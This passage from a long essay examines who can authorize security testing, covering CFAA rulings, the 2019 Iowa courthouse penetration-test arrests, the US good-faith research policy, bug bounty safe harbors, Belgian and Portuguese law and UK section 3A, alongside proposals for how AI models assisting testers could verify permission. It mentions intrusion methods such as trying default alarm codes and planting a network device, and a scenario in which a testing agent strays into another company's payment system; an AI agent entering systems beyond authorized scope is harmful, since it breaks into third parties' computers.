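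Usually, though, a model gets no notice when permission ends. Facebook sent its letter to Power, and Amazon sent its notices to Perplexity. A letter to an AI company doesn't affect the model's conversations unless the company acts on it, for example by keeping a list of sites that have objected. An agent may encounter a block directly, but as Graber pointed out, a block can have causes unrelated to the person it stops. The sensible response is to stop and tell the user rather than look for another way in.

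If an AI company obeyed every objection from a site owner, site owners could decide which competitors their customers may use. For ordinary shopping or reading, the company could tell the user that the site objects and let her decide whether to continue. But a security test is lawful only if the system's owner agrees to it, so the model should stop helping with the test if the owner refuses.

### What a developer should let the tool do

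Smith's opinion settles, for now, who accessed Amazon's store. Perplexity still has to decide whether its assistant should identify itself, enter a store the user did not name, or spend money without asking. A court that finds no CFAA violation has not approved any of these choices. Lenity is also a poor guide to them. It gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt because a judge must rule on an act that is already over. A developer who is unsure what a user wants can have the assistant ask first.

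The ruling even gives developers a reason to be more careful. If the user is legally the one accessing the site, the assistant's choices can expose her to claims she did not expect. A customer who asked for paper towels might prefer another store if she knew that Amazon objected to the assistant. Before logging in, the assistant could tell her about the objection and ask whether to continue, which would also address Amazon's complaint that she never chose the store.

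The stakes are higher in security work. If the hired tester sets an agent to work on the customer portal, and it finds and follows a connection to another company's payment system, Smith's reasoning suggests that the tester accessed that system. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and she did not intend this. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the oral argument whether an AI agent ever has intent, and the panel did not need to answer. Nobody may be liable under the CFAA, even though the second company suffered a break-in. Some laws, such as the UK's, also punish suppliers of hacking tools, but liability depends on what the supplier intended or believed. The developer can prevent the problem more directly by having the agent check each new system against the scope document before entering it.

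Permission can also end while an agent is working. The company might call off the test on Friday morning, after the tester has left the agent to run over the weekend. The agent should stop on the end date in the scope document, and the tester needs a way to stop it sooner. It also helps if the system owner can recognize the agent's traffic and knows whom to call. A label like the one Amazon wanted from Comet would identify the traffic, but some tests only work if the agent looks like an ordinary visitor. For those, a telephone number in the scope document has to be enough.

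### The former employee's old permission

The former employee who still wants to test the portal doesn't realize that he no longer has permission. His permission came with his job, so it probably ended when he left, even if nobody wrote to him and his login still works. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), which both 2016 decisions cite, the Ninth Circuit held that a person who uses a computer after his employer has withdrawn permission acts without authorization. If the former employee used the portal, whether he committed a crime would depend largely on what he knew, and a canceled login or a letter would be the best evidence of that.

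The model has no such evidence. If it asks the former employee whether he has permission, he will say yes and believe it. But if it asks whether he still works for the company, or who there knows that he is testing this week, he will probably tell the truth, and his answer will show that he needs to check. The hired tester can easily answer the same questions in a minute. The intruder can lie, so the questions do little to stop him, but they may keep the former employee out of court.

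He might then say that a friend on his old team told him to go ahead and lent him her login. After the 2016 *Nosal* decision, this would not protect him, because the friend only holds an account and the company has not agreed. The model should explain that the friend's permission is not the company's, and ask who at the company has the authority to approve a test.

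## Who can give permission: the Iowa courthouse arrests

A real organization can sign a real contract for a penetration test and still lack the power to approve the test. In September 2019, an Iowa sheriff had two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, arrested at a county courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired their firm to try to get in. They faced charges of burglary and later of trespass. It was not a CFAA case, because the charges concerned entry into a building, not a computer. But the officials argued over whose permission counts when one body uses a place and another owns it, a problem that computer owners also face.

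### An ambiguous contract

DeMercurio and Wynn worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security firm that had done a similar job for Iowa's courts in 2015. According to Fairmont Sentinel's *Iowa* (2019), the new contract was worth $75,000 and described a "physical penetration test" of buildings as well as tests of computer systems. It named the Dallas County Courthouse, in the town of Adel, as one of three places where Coalfire would try to collect documents. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) explains that the testers could pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. They could not force doors open or subvert alarms.

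Other terms were hard to reconcile with these. The contract's rules of engagement, which set out how the test would work, allowed lockpicking. One clause set the hours as 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening."

The testers say they settled such details with the court administration in a two-hour phone call that covered floor plans and methods of attack. Nobody recorded the call. The court administration also asked Coalfire not to warn local police or security staff, since part of the test was to see how they would respond.

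### Thirteen minutes with the deputies

*Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) reconstructs the night largely from police body camera footage. They wrote it for their lawsuit against the sheriff, so its remarks about his motives call for caution, but most of the times and quotations below come from the recordings.

Shortly after midnight on September 11, the testers found a courthouse door that had not latched. They closed it so that it locked, then opened it again with a notched plastic cutting board. In Dark Reading's *Pen Testers Who Got Arrested Doing Their Jobs Tell All* (2020), they describe typing the alarm system's default code and some easily guessed ones before the alarm sounded. After it sounded, they kept looking for weaknesses while waiting to see whether anyone would come. At three other buildings they had tested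 that week, the alarms had not alerted the police.

This time officers came. The testers walked downstairs with their hands raised and gave a deputy their driver's licenses and a letter of authorization signed by three court employees. Wynn offered to show the officers the full contract on his laptop, but nobody looked at it. Sergeant Vanderleest phoned one of the signers, Andrew Shirley, who said he thought the letter "covered the situation." About 13 minutes after the testers came out, a deputy told them they could leave.

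KrebsOnSecurity, quoting an Ars Technica article, gives a less favorable version, in which one contact listed on the letter did not answer and another doubted that the men had permission for physical break-ins. Both versions could be true if officers tried to reach several of the signers, in which case the signers disagreed about what the letter allowed.

The testers were still chatting with the deputies when Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He told the testers the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts. "This is the address they gave us," DeMercurio replied. Within a minute, Leonard asked another officer to take the men in.

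Shirley insisted to Leonard by phone that the testers were doing their job. Leonard later testified that he disbelieved Shirley because he would not come to the jail, but Shirley denies that anyone asked him to. On the recordings, Leonard objects only that the state had no authority over the building, and Vanderleest agreed under oath that this was the essence of the sheriff's argument all night. Leonard's objection to the state's authority is therefore the likelier reason for the arrest.

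At a hearing that morning, a magistrate raised bail from $5,000 to $50,000 for each man. She later said that nobody had told her the state's courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. They spent about 20 hours in custody.

### How the case ended

The court administration soon withdrew its support for the testers. Its technology staff said they had wanted a test of electronic access to court records, not forced entry, according to an Associated Press (2019) report from early October. Yet the day before the arrests, a court employee congratulated the testers on getting into the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, where they had left a business card on a desk. At least one employee evidently knew that the job included entering buildings, though this doesn't prove that anyone had approved a midnight entry in Adel.

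The Iowa Supreme Court hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate. The Associated Press (2019) reported on October 10 that the firm found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision, but no deception by Coalfire or the court administrators. The firm thought their greatest mistake was failing to consider the counties, which provide courthouse security. Chief Justice Mark Cady then banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also required a lawyer to review every such contract and the state court administrator to approve it personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

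Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in late October and dropped them on January 30, 2020. In July 2021 the testers sued the county and Leonard for false arrest, defamation and other wrongs. *Lawsuit over ‘authorized’ courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023) reports that a federal judge, Stephen Locher, dismissed their constitutional claim. Locher was inclined to think that the state's courts can control access to courthouses, but he found it unclear how far they can do so without the sheriff or other officials. The testers therefore had no "clearly established" right not to be arrested, and he sent their other claims back to a state court.

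Those claims were settled on January 21, 2026. Diaz (2026), who was the testers' lawyer, reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 and the testers agreed to drop the suit. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, write that the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. That overstates the settlement, because a payment to end a lawsuit does not decide who had the power to let the testers into the courthouse.

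### Four questions about one letter

The deputies and the sheriff looked at the same facts and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they were answering different questions. Anyone who relies on a document like the testers' letter needs to ask four:

- Is the document genuine?
- Did the person who signed it have power over this target?
- Did the tester's acts stay within its scope?
- Can anyone confirm it now?

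The letter was genuine, but the way the deputies checked it would not have exposed a good forgery. They relied on contacts listed in the letter itself, and a burglar could have listed an accomplice. Finding a number for the court administration independently would have been safer. Leonard conceded that his office could have looked up whether the signers were state employees, but said he hadn't thought of it at one in the morning.

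The main dispute was whether the signers had authority over the building. The county owned the courthouse, and Leonard called the courts a "rent-free tenant." To support the state's authority, the testers pointed out that Iowa's constitution gives its Supreme Court administrative control over the district courts. In 2017 that court had banned weapons from the public areas of courthouses as well as from courtrooms. A judge had also issued an order on security at the Dallas County Courthouse in 2008. The county answered that the court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned building, and that nobody had consulted the county.

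Faegre Baker Daniels thought the courts probably manage security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but was unsure about the rest of the building. On that view, the state could perhaps have let the testers into a courtroom but not through the front door they needed to reach it. The testers could rely on the state's claim in good faith, which makes burglary a poor description of what they did, but the claim was too weak to justify leaving the county out.

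Leonard's complaint that the testers exceeded their scope by forcing the door with a cutting board is weak, because the rules allowed lockpicking and the testers did no damage. The alarm is a harder question. Coalfire denied that the men had tried to turn it off, but by their own account they typed in likely codes, and a correct one would presumably have silenced it. Testers may see that as a routine check for a weak passcode, but a county official could reasonably call it an attempt to subvert the alarm. The two clauses on hours conflict. Midnight in Adel is 11 p.m. Mountain time, which counts as evening under one clause but is five hours too late under the other.

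Shirley answered his phone after midnight and could confirm the arrangement, but he could speak only for the court administration. The call established that the client wanted the test. It didn't resolve the sheriff's objection that the client had no right to order it.

### What belongs in a scope document

A sound scope document should let someone who missed the meetings answer all four questions. The table lists the main parts of such a document and how the Iowa documents handled each one.

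| Part of the document | Question it helps answer | In Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Signers' names and job titles, with an office that outsiders can look up | Is it genuine? | Deputies relied on the contacts in the letter |
| Who owns and who runs each target, with the consent of each | Did the signer have power over it? | Nobody had asked the county |
| Allowed and forbidden methods, with examples | Did the acts stay within scope? | Lockpicking allowed, forcing doors forbidden |
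| Dates and hours, in the target's time zone | Did the acts stay within scope? | Two clauses that conflicted, in another time zone |
| Contacts who can answer at any hour and stop the test | Can anyone confirm it now? | One vouched for the testers; another reportedly had doubts |

The document should also list the exact targets and any exclusions, and specify which clause applies if two conflict. DeMercurio and Wynn now advise testers to have lawyers review the contract and to record their phone calls.

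Testers most easily overlook the consent of owners other than the client. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that when a client's chief security officer names the IP addresses to test, his firm typically treats that as enough permission. In Iowa, the firm had assumed that the court system controlled the courthouses. Chris Nickerson, who founded another security consultancy, put more of the blame on firms like Coalfire. He argued that they have to teach customers about such pitfalls, for instance by asking whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree.

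A computer, like a building, may belong to someone other than the client who orders the test. A company's website often runs on a hosting company's machines, which other customers may share. The hosting company may allow customers to test their own software but forbid them to flood the network with traffic. Outside firms may also run the login page, the email or the payment system, and the client cannot consent for them. In *Power Ventures*, the users' permission was not enough once Facebook, which stored the data, had refused. By the same reasoning, a client's signature might not protect a tester whom the hosting company has told to stop. The scope document should therefore name the operator of every system and either attach the operator's consent or cite its published rules on testing.

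At the Polk County Courthouse in Des Moines, the testers had plugged a device into a network switch to give themselves remote access. By their account, the county did not know about the device until after the arrests in Adel, when officials removed it. If county offices used the same network, it was unclear whether the state could authorize testing it, just as it was unclear whether the state could authorize entry to the building.

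### What a model with tools could check

The deputies could read the letter, see the testers in person, check their identity cards and make phone calls, but officials still spent years disputing whether the men had permission. A model in an ordinary chat has much less evidence to check, but it can read a whole contract in seconds. A model given Coalfire's rules of engagement a week before the arrests could have pointed out the conflicting hours and asked who owned the courthouse. When two clauses conflict, a model should follow the stricter one until the client resolves the conflict in writing.

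A model that can look things up on the internet could also ask for proof that the user controls the target. The method is simple:

1. The AI company's software generates a random string of characters, called a token, for this user and this target.
2. The user places the token in the domain's public address records, or in a file on the website.
3. The software looks for the token there and goes ahead only if it matches.

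Certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for a website's identity to browsers, use this kind of check before issuing a certificate. Some commercial website scanners also won't run until the customer has passed one.

A token in the domain's settings shows control of the name, but the owner of a name can point it at anyone's computer. An intruder could register a new domain, place the token in its settings, and point the name at a bank's server, and the scan would hit the bank. A token in a file on the website is better evidence of control over the server, because the intruder cannot normally put a file on the bank's machine. But an intruder who has already broken in can, and the file would then show only that they had got in, not that anyone had allowed it, like the business card that the testers left in Des Moines. Requiring the token in both places is safer than requiring it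 in only one.

For the customer portal, the hired tester would probably have to ask her client to place the token. This takes a few minutes and shows that someone with technical control of the portal currently knows about the test. The former employee would also have to ask, and would learn that his permission had ended, unless the company had forgotten to cancel his access to the domain's settings and he could place the token himself. The intruder would usually fail. A fresh token comes closer to the deputies' phone call than any other evidence a model could request, and unlike a phone number printed on a letter, it does not depend on a contact the user supplies.

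A model can also look for a published testing policy, such as Mozilla's, and compare the user's target and methods with it. It should find the policy on the owner's website instead of accepting a pasted copy. Such a policy covers only systems its publisher has the authority to open to testing.

A token doesn't show whether the person who placed it had the authority to approve an attack. A junior administrator may control a company's domain settings but have no right to let strangers into its customer database. The state's court staff had offices in the Adel courthouse, but the sheriff still denied that they could authorize a break-in. An AI company that has verified a tester's identity still doesn't know whether someone with authority approved the attack, because her credentials don't show who owns the target.

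A model also can't see private agreements or later disputes about them. DeMercurio and Wynn say that they made the plan clear to their clients in the unrecorded call, but the clients said afterward that they had never meant to approve a break-in. If a tester tells a model that the client has agreed by phone to a method that the contract forbids, the model should ask her to get the change in writing before it helps with that method.

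A model also can't simply ask the target's security team to confirm a test, because the client may want to keep the test secret from that team. It is better for the client's named contact to place the token, since that person already knows about the test. Before helping with the attack, the model should also ask the tester who owns the computers that the portal runs on and whether that owner has agreed, because Coalfire learned who owned the courthouse only after its testers had gone to jail.

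## Good faith as a ground for not prosecuting: the US policy on security research

Some security researchers look for flaws in systems that nobody hired them to test. They have no scope document, so a researcher who gets past a login may break the CFAA even if she is careful and her findings are useful. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge such researchers if they had acted in good faith, even if their access was unauthorized. The policy doesn't make that access authorized under the CFAA.

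### What counts as good faith

The policy is part of the Justice Manual, the US Department of Justice's handbook for prosecutors. The relevant section, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, lists eight factors that prosecutors should consider before they bring a case, such as how sensitive the computer was and how much harm the access was likely to do. Under the last factor, a prosecutor should decline the case if the available evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so.

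The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights, who had recommended it in 2021 for exemptions from a law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It has three parts:

- The researcher accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- She works in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- She uses what she learns "primarily" to make that class of device, machine or online service safer, or to protect the people who use it.

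The definition restricts a researcher's reasons for accessing a computer more tightly than her use of the findings. Their primary use must be to promote safety, but she could presumably also describe the flaw in a conference talk or mention it to attract clients. She must design the work to avoid harm, so an accident need not disqualify her if she took care to prevent one.

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected purpose as a test of whether someone exceeds authorized access, so a bad motive can't turn permitted access into a crime. The policy is consistent with that ruling because it uses purpose only in the defendant's favor, treating a good motive as a possible reason not to charge someone for access that nobody permitted.

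Calling something research is not enough to show good faith. The department gives the example of looking for security holes in order to extort the owner, which "might be called 'research,'" but is not in good faith.

For federal prosecutors, the rest of the policy settles several disputes that the courts had left open. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as folders or accounts. A written rule can still make access to one of those areas unauthorized if it bans the person from that area in all circumstances. Prosecutors will not bring cases over embellished dating profiles or fictional accounts on hiring websites, so Wilson and Mislove would now get a clearer answer than the department's witness gave in *Sandvig*. But once a person has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter,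 as Power Ventures did, the department will treat any further access as unauthorized.

### Whom the policy binds

All federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, according to Legal News (2022). If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it. These checks make it harder for one overzealous prosecutor to ignore the policy, but the department states that the policy creates no rights that anyone can rely on in court. If a prosecutor misjudged a researcher's good faith, she would have to defend herself under the CFAA.

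The policy also does not bind anyone outside the department, so a company can still sue a researcher who finds a flaw in its systems. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), EFF objected that the policy leaves researchers exposed to civil suits under the CFAA and to state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal law. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* questions how much the policy changed the department's approach to cases.

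The policy appears to still be in force in 2026. The Justice Department has archived its press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, with a warning that the information may be outdated, but the warning applies to the press release, not the manual. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quoted Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, as saying that the department's language "provides a lot of clarity" to researchers. A future administration could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

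### Standing permission from the owner

A system owner can offer firmer protection by giving permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may test and how to report the flaws they find. A company with a bug bounty program also pays for reports. Mozilla's promise to researchers is one example of such advance permission. It authorizes members of the public to test within set limits, as a scope document does for a hired tester, but without negotiation.

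GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* describe research that follows the policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and other computer laws. The rules also limit testing to sites that researchers know GitHub operates, because other companies run some of GitHub's subdomains. A similar warning about the courthouse would have helped Coalfire's testers.

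This kind of promise protects a researcher better than the charging policy does, but only within the published scope. If the owner has authorized her access, a CFAA case against her lacks its central element, whether a prosecutor or a private company brings it.

HackerOne, which runs such programs for other organizations, offers them a standard text, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith. An organization that adopts the text treats good-faith research as authorized and waives any terms of service that conflict with it. If someone else sues the researcher, the organization will make it known that she acted in good faith.

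HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises that an organization should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices. This is fairer to the researcher than leaving the decision to the owner of the system whose flaw she exposed, though she gets no neutral judge unless the dispute reaches a court.

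HackerOne (2026) announced a companion text for research on AI systems in January, partly because Cohen thought the Justice Department's language might not cover all such research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who investigate an "unintended outcome" as well as those who look for security flaws. A researcher could therefore study why a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, even if no hacker could use what she finds. The statement also gives examples of conduct that may not be in good faith:

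- withholding findings until someone pays
- damaging systems unnecessarily or taking sensitive data
- copying the AI system to build a competing product

A company can use this text to authorize research only on its own AI system. Its safe harbor doesn't protect someone who uses its AI model to look for flaws in a bank's website, because the bank has not agreed. Pending state laws would not protect them either. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none protects AI-assisted security research. Michigan's bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model) as a critical risk, which would give them another reason to refuse researchers' requests.

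### Protection by statute in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium protects researchers even when the owner has not invited them. Hacking without permission used to be a crime there whatever the motive, but the legislature changed this in 2023, as DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) explains. Today the law can excuse unauthorized access, the copying of data and even the development of hacking tools, if a researcher needed them to find and report a flaw. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency that receives the reports, sets out the main conditions:

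- The researcher does no more than she needs to show that the flaw exists. If a small demonstration is enough, she stops there.
- She has no intent to defraud or cause harm, and she doesn't try to make money from the flaw unless the organization agreed to a reward beforehand.
- She sends a short notice to the organization and the agency within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
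- She doesn't publish details that identify the flaw or the organization without the agency's consent. If she formally asks to publish and hears nothing for 90 days, she may assume that the agency has no objection.

The agency says methods such as malware, phishing, brute-force password attacks and floods of traffic may be disproportionate. A researcher needs a written agreement before starting work on the systems of a few bodies, including the police, the defense ministry and the largest class of nuclear sites.

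The protection covers criminal and civil liability, but only under Belgian law and for systems in Belgium. A researcher in Ghent who tests a server in Ohio could still face a case in the United States. The agency reviews whether a researcher met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can make the final decision.

Portugal published a similar exemption in December 2025, and the decree takes effect on April 3, 2026, according to *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (Cruz Santos, 2026). Researchers must report a flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, among others (Woolslayer, 2025, *A Safer Future for Security Research*). Within ten days of the fix, they must also delete any data they obtained. Like Belgium, Portugal rules out phishing, malware and attacks that disrupt a service.

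According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, researchers also must not violate protected personal data. This condition could be hard to meet, since a person who discovers that a website leaks customer records has often seen at least one of them. The Belgian agency takes a more practical approach in its guidance, accepting that researchers may come across personal data and telling them to handle as little as possible.

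| Protection | Must the owner agree first? | What it protects against | Who decides whether the researcher qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy | No | Federal charges under the CFAA | Federal prosecutors |
| Company safe harbor | Yes, through a published policy | Legal action by that company, and claims that it gave no permission | The company and the researcher, then a court |
| Belgian law | No, except for a few sensitive bodies | Criminal and civil liability in Belgium | Judicial authorities |
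| Portuguese law | No | Punishment under the cybercrime law | Prosecutors and courts |

### The proposed defense in the UK

The UK government has promised to change the Computer Misuse Act but has moved more slowly. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. Such a defense would let a court acquit a researcher even if she had done everything the offense describes.

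In a parliamentary debate in February, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), one member argued that the act stops ethical hackers from identifying risks to critical infrastructure. Ben Spencer, speaking for the official opposition, proposed a clause requiring the government to review the need for a defense within a year of the bill becoming law.

By May the government had included reform of the act in its National Security Bill. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, praised officials for talking to researchers but told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defense they had hoped for (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections*). In July, police leaders cited the prosecution over the Transport for London hack as they pressed for another measure, Cybercrime Risk Orders (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for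 Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Unless Parliament enacts a defense that covers uninvited research, British researchers will have to rely on owners' permission and prosecutors' restraint.

### Acting first and claiming good faith later

All these schemes use vague terms. Suppose a researcher changes a number in a web address and sees a stranger's medical record. If she opens ten more records to learn whether the flaw affects every patient, prosecutors may disagree about whether that was proportionate or snooping. A list of banned methods makes it clearer to researchers what is prohibited, but it also rules out some useful tests. For example, phishing is a common way into a company, so it is useful to test whether employees fall for it, but it is reasonable to expect a researcher to ask their employer first.

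Firm deadlines also reduce officials' discretion, but they can be harsh. A Belgian researcher who first notifies the agency on the third day loses her protection, even if the delay harmed nobody. An American prosecutor could overlook a similar delay or decide that it showed bad faith.

Before Portugal's law passed, Joana Bernardo, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm VdA, raised the more basic objection that letting hackers escape punishment when they claim to be looking for flaws could encourage break-ins and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the damage. She is right that the owner loses the power to refuse. But a claim alone doesn't satisfy the conditions, and some are hard to fake after an arrest. The Belgian agency advises researchers to identify themselves during a test, for instance with a label in their web traffic, and to keep logs. It also recommends reporting before the organization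 starts to resist or the police begin to investigate. A report sent that early is good evidence of good faith because the researcher wrote it before she needed an excuse.

The AT&T case shows that conduct can be better evidence than a stated purpose. Auernheimer may have wanted to expose a real flaw, but a handful of email addresses would have been enough to prove it existed. The mass collection and his approach to the press would probably both have violated the Belgian conditions, and an American prosecutor could doubt that anyone had designed the collection to avoid harm.

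Good conduct can hide a bad purpose. An intruder could report a flaw on time but secretly keep a copy of the customer database.

### What a model can build into its help

When a model answers a request, most of the evidence of the user's good faith doesn't exist yet. The model can still shape its help so that she would have to take extra steps to misuse it.

A model can start by limiting its help to what the owner's disclosure policy covers. A user who argues that the Justice Department permits good-faith research is partly right about federal prosecutors, but the department's charging policy doesn't give her the owner's permission. Belgian law gives her a better argument, since it does not require the owner's agreement in most cases. But a model often can't tell where a server is, and it can't know whether she will report what she finds. A company could reasonably have its model require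 the owner's permission before writing a working exploit, even for users in Belgium.

The model can also favor tests that prove a flaw without doing damage. For example, a user who wants to show that one customer can read another's records can create two test accounts and try to read one account's records from the other. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic similarly limits people who test its own systems to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists. Keeping the demonstration small reduces the harm if the user is an intruder but doesn't remove it, because the intruder still learns that the flaw is real.

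If the model works as an agent, it can follow more of the conditions itself. It can label its traffic, keep a log, and stop as soon as it has shown the flaw. It can also avoid saving personal data, which is safer than relying on the user to delete it later.

Other conditions depend on the user. The model has to rely on her to send the report, keep the details private until the owner has fixed the flaw, and not sell them to someone else. It may get a warning if she later asks for help with an email that offers the owner silence in return for money, but not if she writes the email herself. If asked, the model should refuse to write the email, but it can explain how to claim a reward if the company has a bounty program.

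The model's decision about the customer portal would be easier if the company had published a policy allowing the public to test the portal. The hired tester, the former employee and the intruder could then all test within the policy's limits, unless it excluded former staff, and the model could give each of them the same limited help without working out who was who. If the tester's contract allowed more than the policy did, she would still need to show permission for the additional testing. The intruder might exploit a flaw instead of reporting it, but the company would have accepted some of that risk by inviting strangers to look for flaws.

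If the company has no such policy, the model should decline to help the former employee attack the portal. If he found a flaw before learning that his permission had ended, the model should tell him to stop testing, and it can suggest that he talk to a lawyer, since a report may be evidence against him. It should still help him write the report if he wants to send one, because the company needs to know about the flaw and an intruder would gain very little from the same help.

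## What a supplier of hacking tools must believe: section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act

A model that answers a request in a chat gives the user a script, a command or an explanation, but it does not enter anyone's computer. It is therefore more like someone who supplies a hacking tool than someone who breaks in. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets out separate offenses for suppliers.

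### Intending misuse and believing it likely

Parliament approved section 3A in 2006 to deal with the market in malware and "hacker tools". The current text, published as *Computer misuse offences*, creates three offenses:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, intending it to be used in a hacking offense
- supplying or offering to supply an article, believing that it is likely to be used in one
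- obtaining an article to use in a hacking offense, or to pass on for such use

The hacking offenses are unauthorized access, unauthorized acts that impair a computer, and unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage. An "article" can be any program or data in electronic form, so a script of a few lines counts, and written instructions might too. The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years.

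Suppose a programmer sells software that floods websites with traffic. If she advertises it as a way to take revenge on a rival, she intends her buyers to attack someone. If she would rather they didn't, but expects them to after reading their messages, she only believes an attack is likely. She is guilty in both cases because she supplied the software. If she had written it and kept it to herself, she would be guilty only if she intended someone to commit a crime with it.

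A supplier would not be guilty just because she felt uneasy about a buyer. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, requires belief rather than mere suspicion.

### How prosecutors judge what is likely

The act doesn't define "likely". The guidance directs prosecutors to what the article does and to "what, if any, thought the suspect gave to who would use it". It contrasts a supplier who circulates a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with one who posts it openly. Prosecutors should also consider five questions:

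- Did the developer make it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a hacking offense?
- Is it available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do many people use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installation base?
- How does the context of the offense compare with the tool's original purpose?

Security professionals had opposed the clause before it became law. ZDNet UK's *Updated Computer Misuse Act* (2006) reports that the Earl of Northesk, a Conservative peer, tried and failed to delete the words about likely use. *New legislation for IT developers* (Howell, 2006) quotes the Home Office minister Vernon Coaker, who accepted that people had "rightly" raised concerns about penetration testers but defended the offense.

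The guidance appeared at the end of 2007 but did not settle what "likely" means. Richard Clayton recalled in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that the Home Office had suggested a 50% test while the bill was in Parliament, but the guidance contains no such figure. It also governs only the decision to charge someone, so a court could read the word differently.

Clayton's example of the problem was nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network and the services they offer. Defenders and intruders both use it. Does a well-meaning person who puts it on a website commit an offense if many criminals download it? Nmap does well on the question about installation base because it has many users, but a new tool has none when it is released. The question about commercial sale makes little sense for software that its authors give away. One commenter on Clayton's post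 had already taken down a page of security tools and did not expect to restore it until the law was clearer.

Prosecutors following the guidance would be very unlikely to charge anyone over a web browser, though Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) mentions a theory that the clause could outlaw browsers because they can open a badly protected machine. The worry about new exploit code was more realistic, and it lasted. The security company Rapid7 (2021) argued that defenders need such code to be widely available so that they can find their own weaknesses, and proposed exempting some articles with legitimate uses from the second offense. When prosecutors revised the guidance in 2020, they added public interest factors such as the damage to the victim and the steps a suspect took to hide their identity. The CyberUp Campaign objected in *Updated prosecutorial guidance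 'does not provide certainty'* that the revision fell short of what legal experts had recommended.

The prosecutions in the guidance don't test the clause much. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to a section 3A offense, among others, after attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. He appealed his two-year sentence and lost. Mudd, another young offender, wrote a program for flooding websites, used it himself and sold it to others, which led to 1.7 million attacks. Neither man resembles a researcher who publishes a tool in good faith, and because both admitted their offenses, neither court had to decide how likely misuse must be.

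### What a tool is mainly for

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower test. Article 6 requires countries to punish people who make or supply a device, including a program, designed or adapted "primarily" to commit a hacking offense, if they intend it to be used for one. It expressly exempts people whose purpose is not to commit an offense, such as those doing authorized testing or protecting a computer system.

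The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001) describes the treaty's "primarily" test as a reasonable compromise that is likely to exclude most dual-use devices. The report is helpful but not binding, since it states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Section 3A has no exception for testing. A tester may not need one, because breaking into a system with its owner's consent isn't a hacking offense, and a tool meant only for that work isn't meant for a crime. An exception would matter more to someone who publishes a tool for testers knowing that a few criminals will download it too, because section 3A might not protect that person, though Article 6 does.

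Germany's version of the offense, section 202c of its criminal code, covers programs whose purpose is to commit a hacking offense. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law put them at risk. The first managed a security firm that carried out penetration tests, partly with malware from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave students tools such as nmap and posted them on his homepage, where anyone could download them. He knew that a small share of his students had used them illegally. The third used nmap on his Linux computer.

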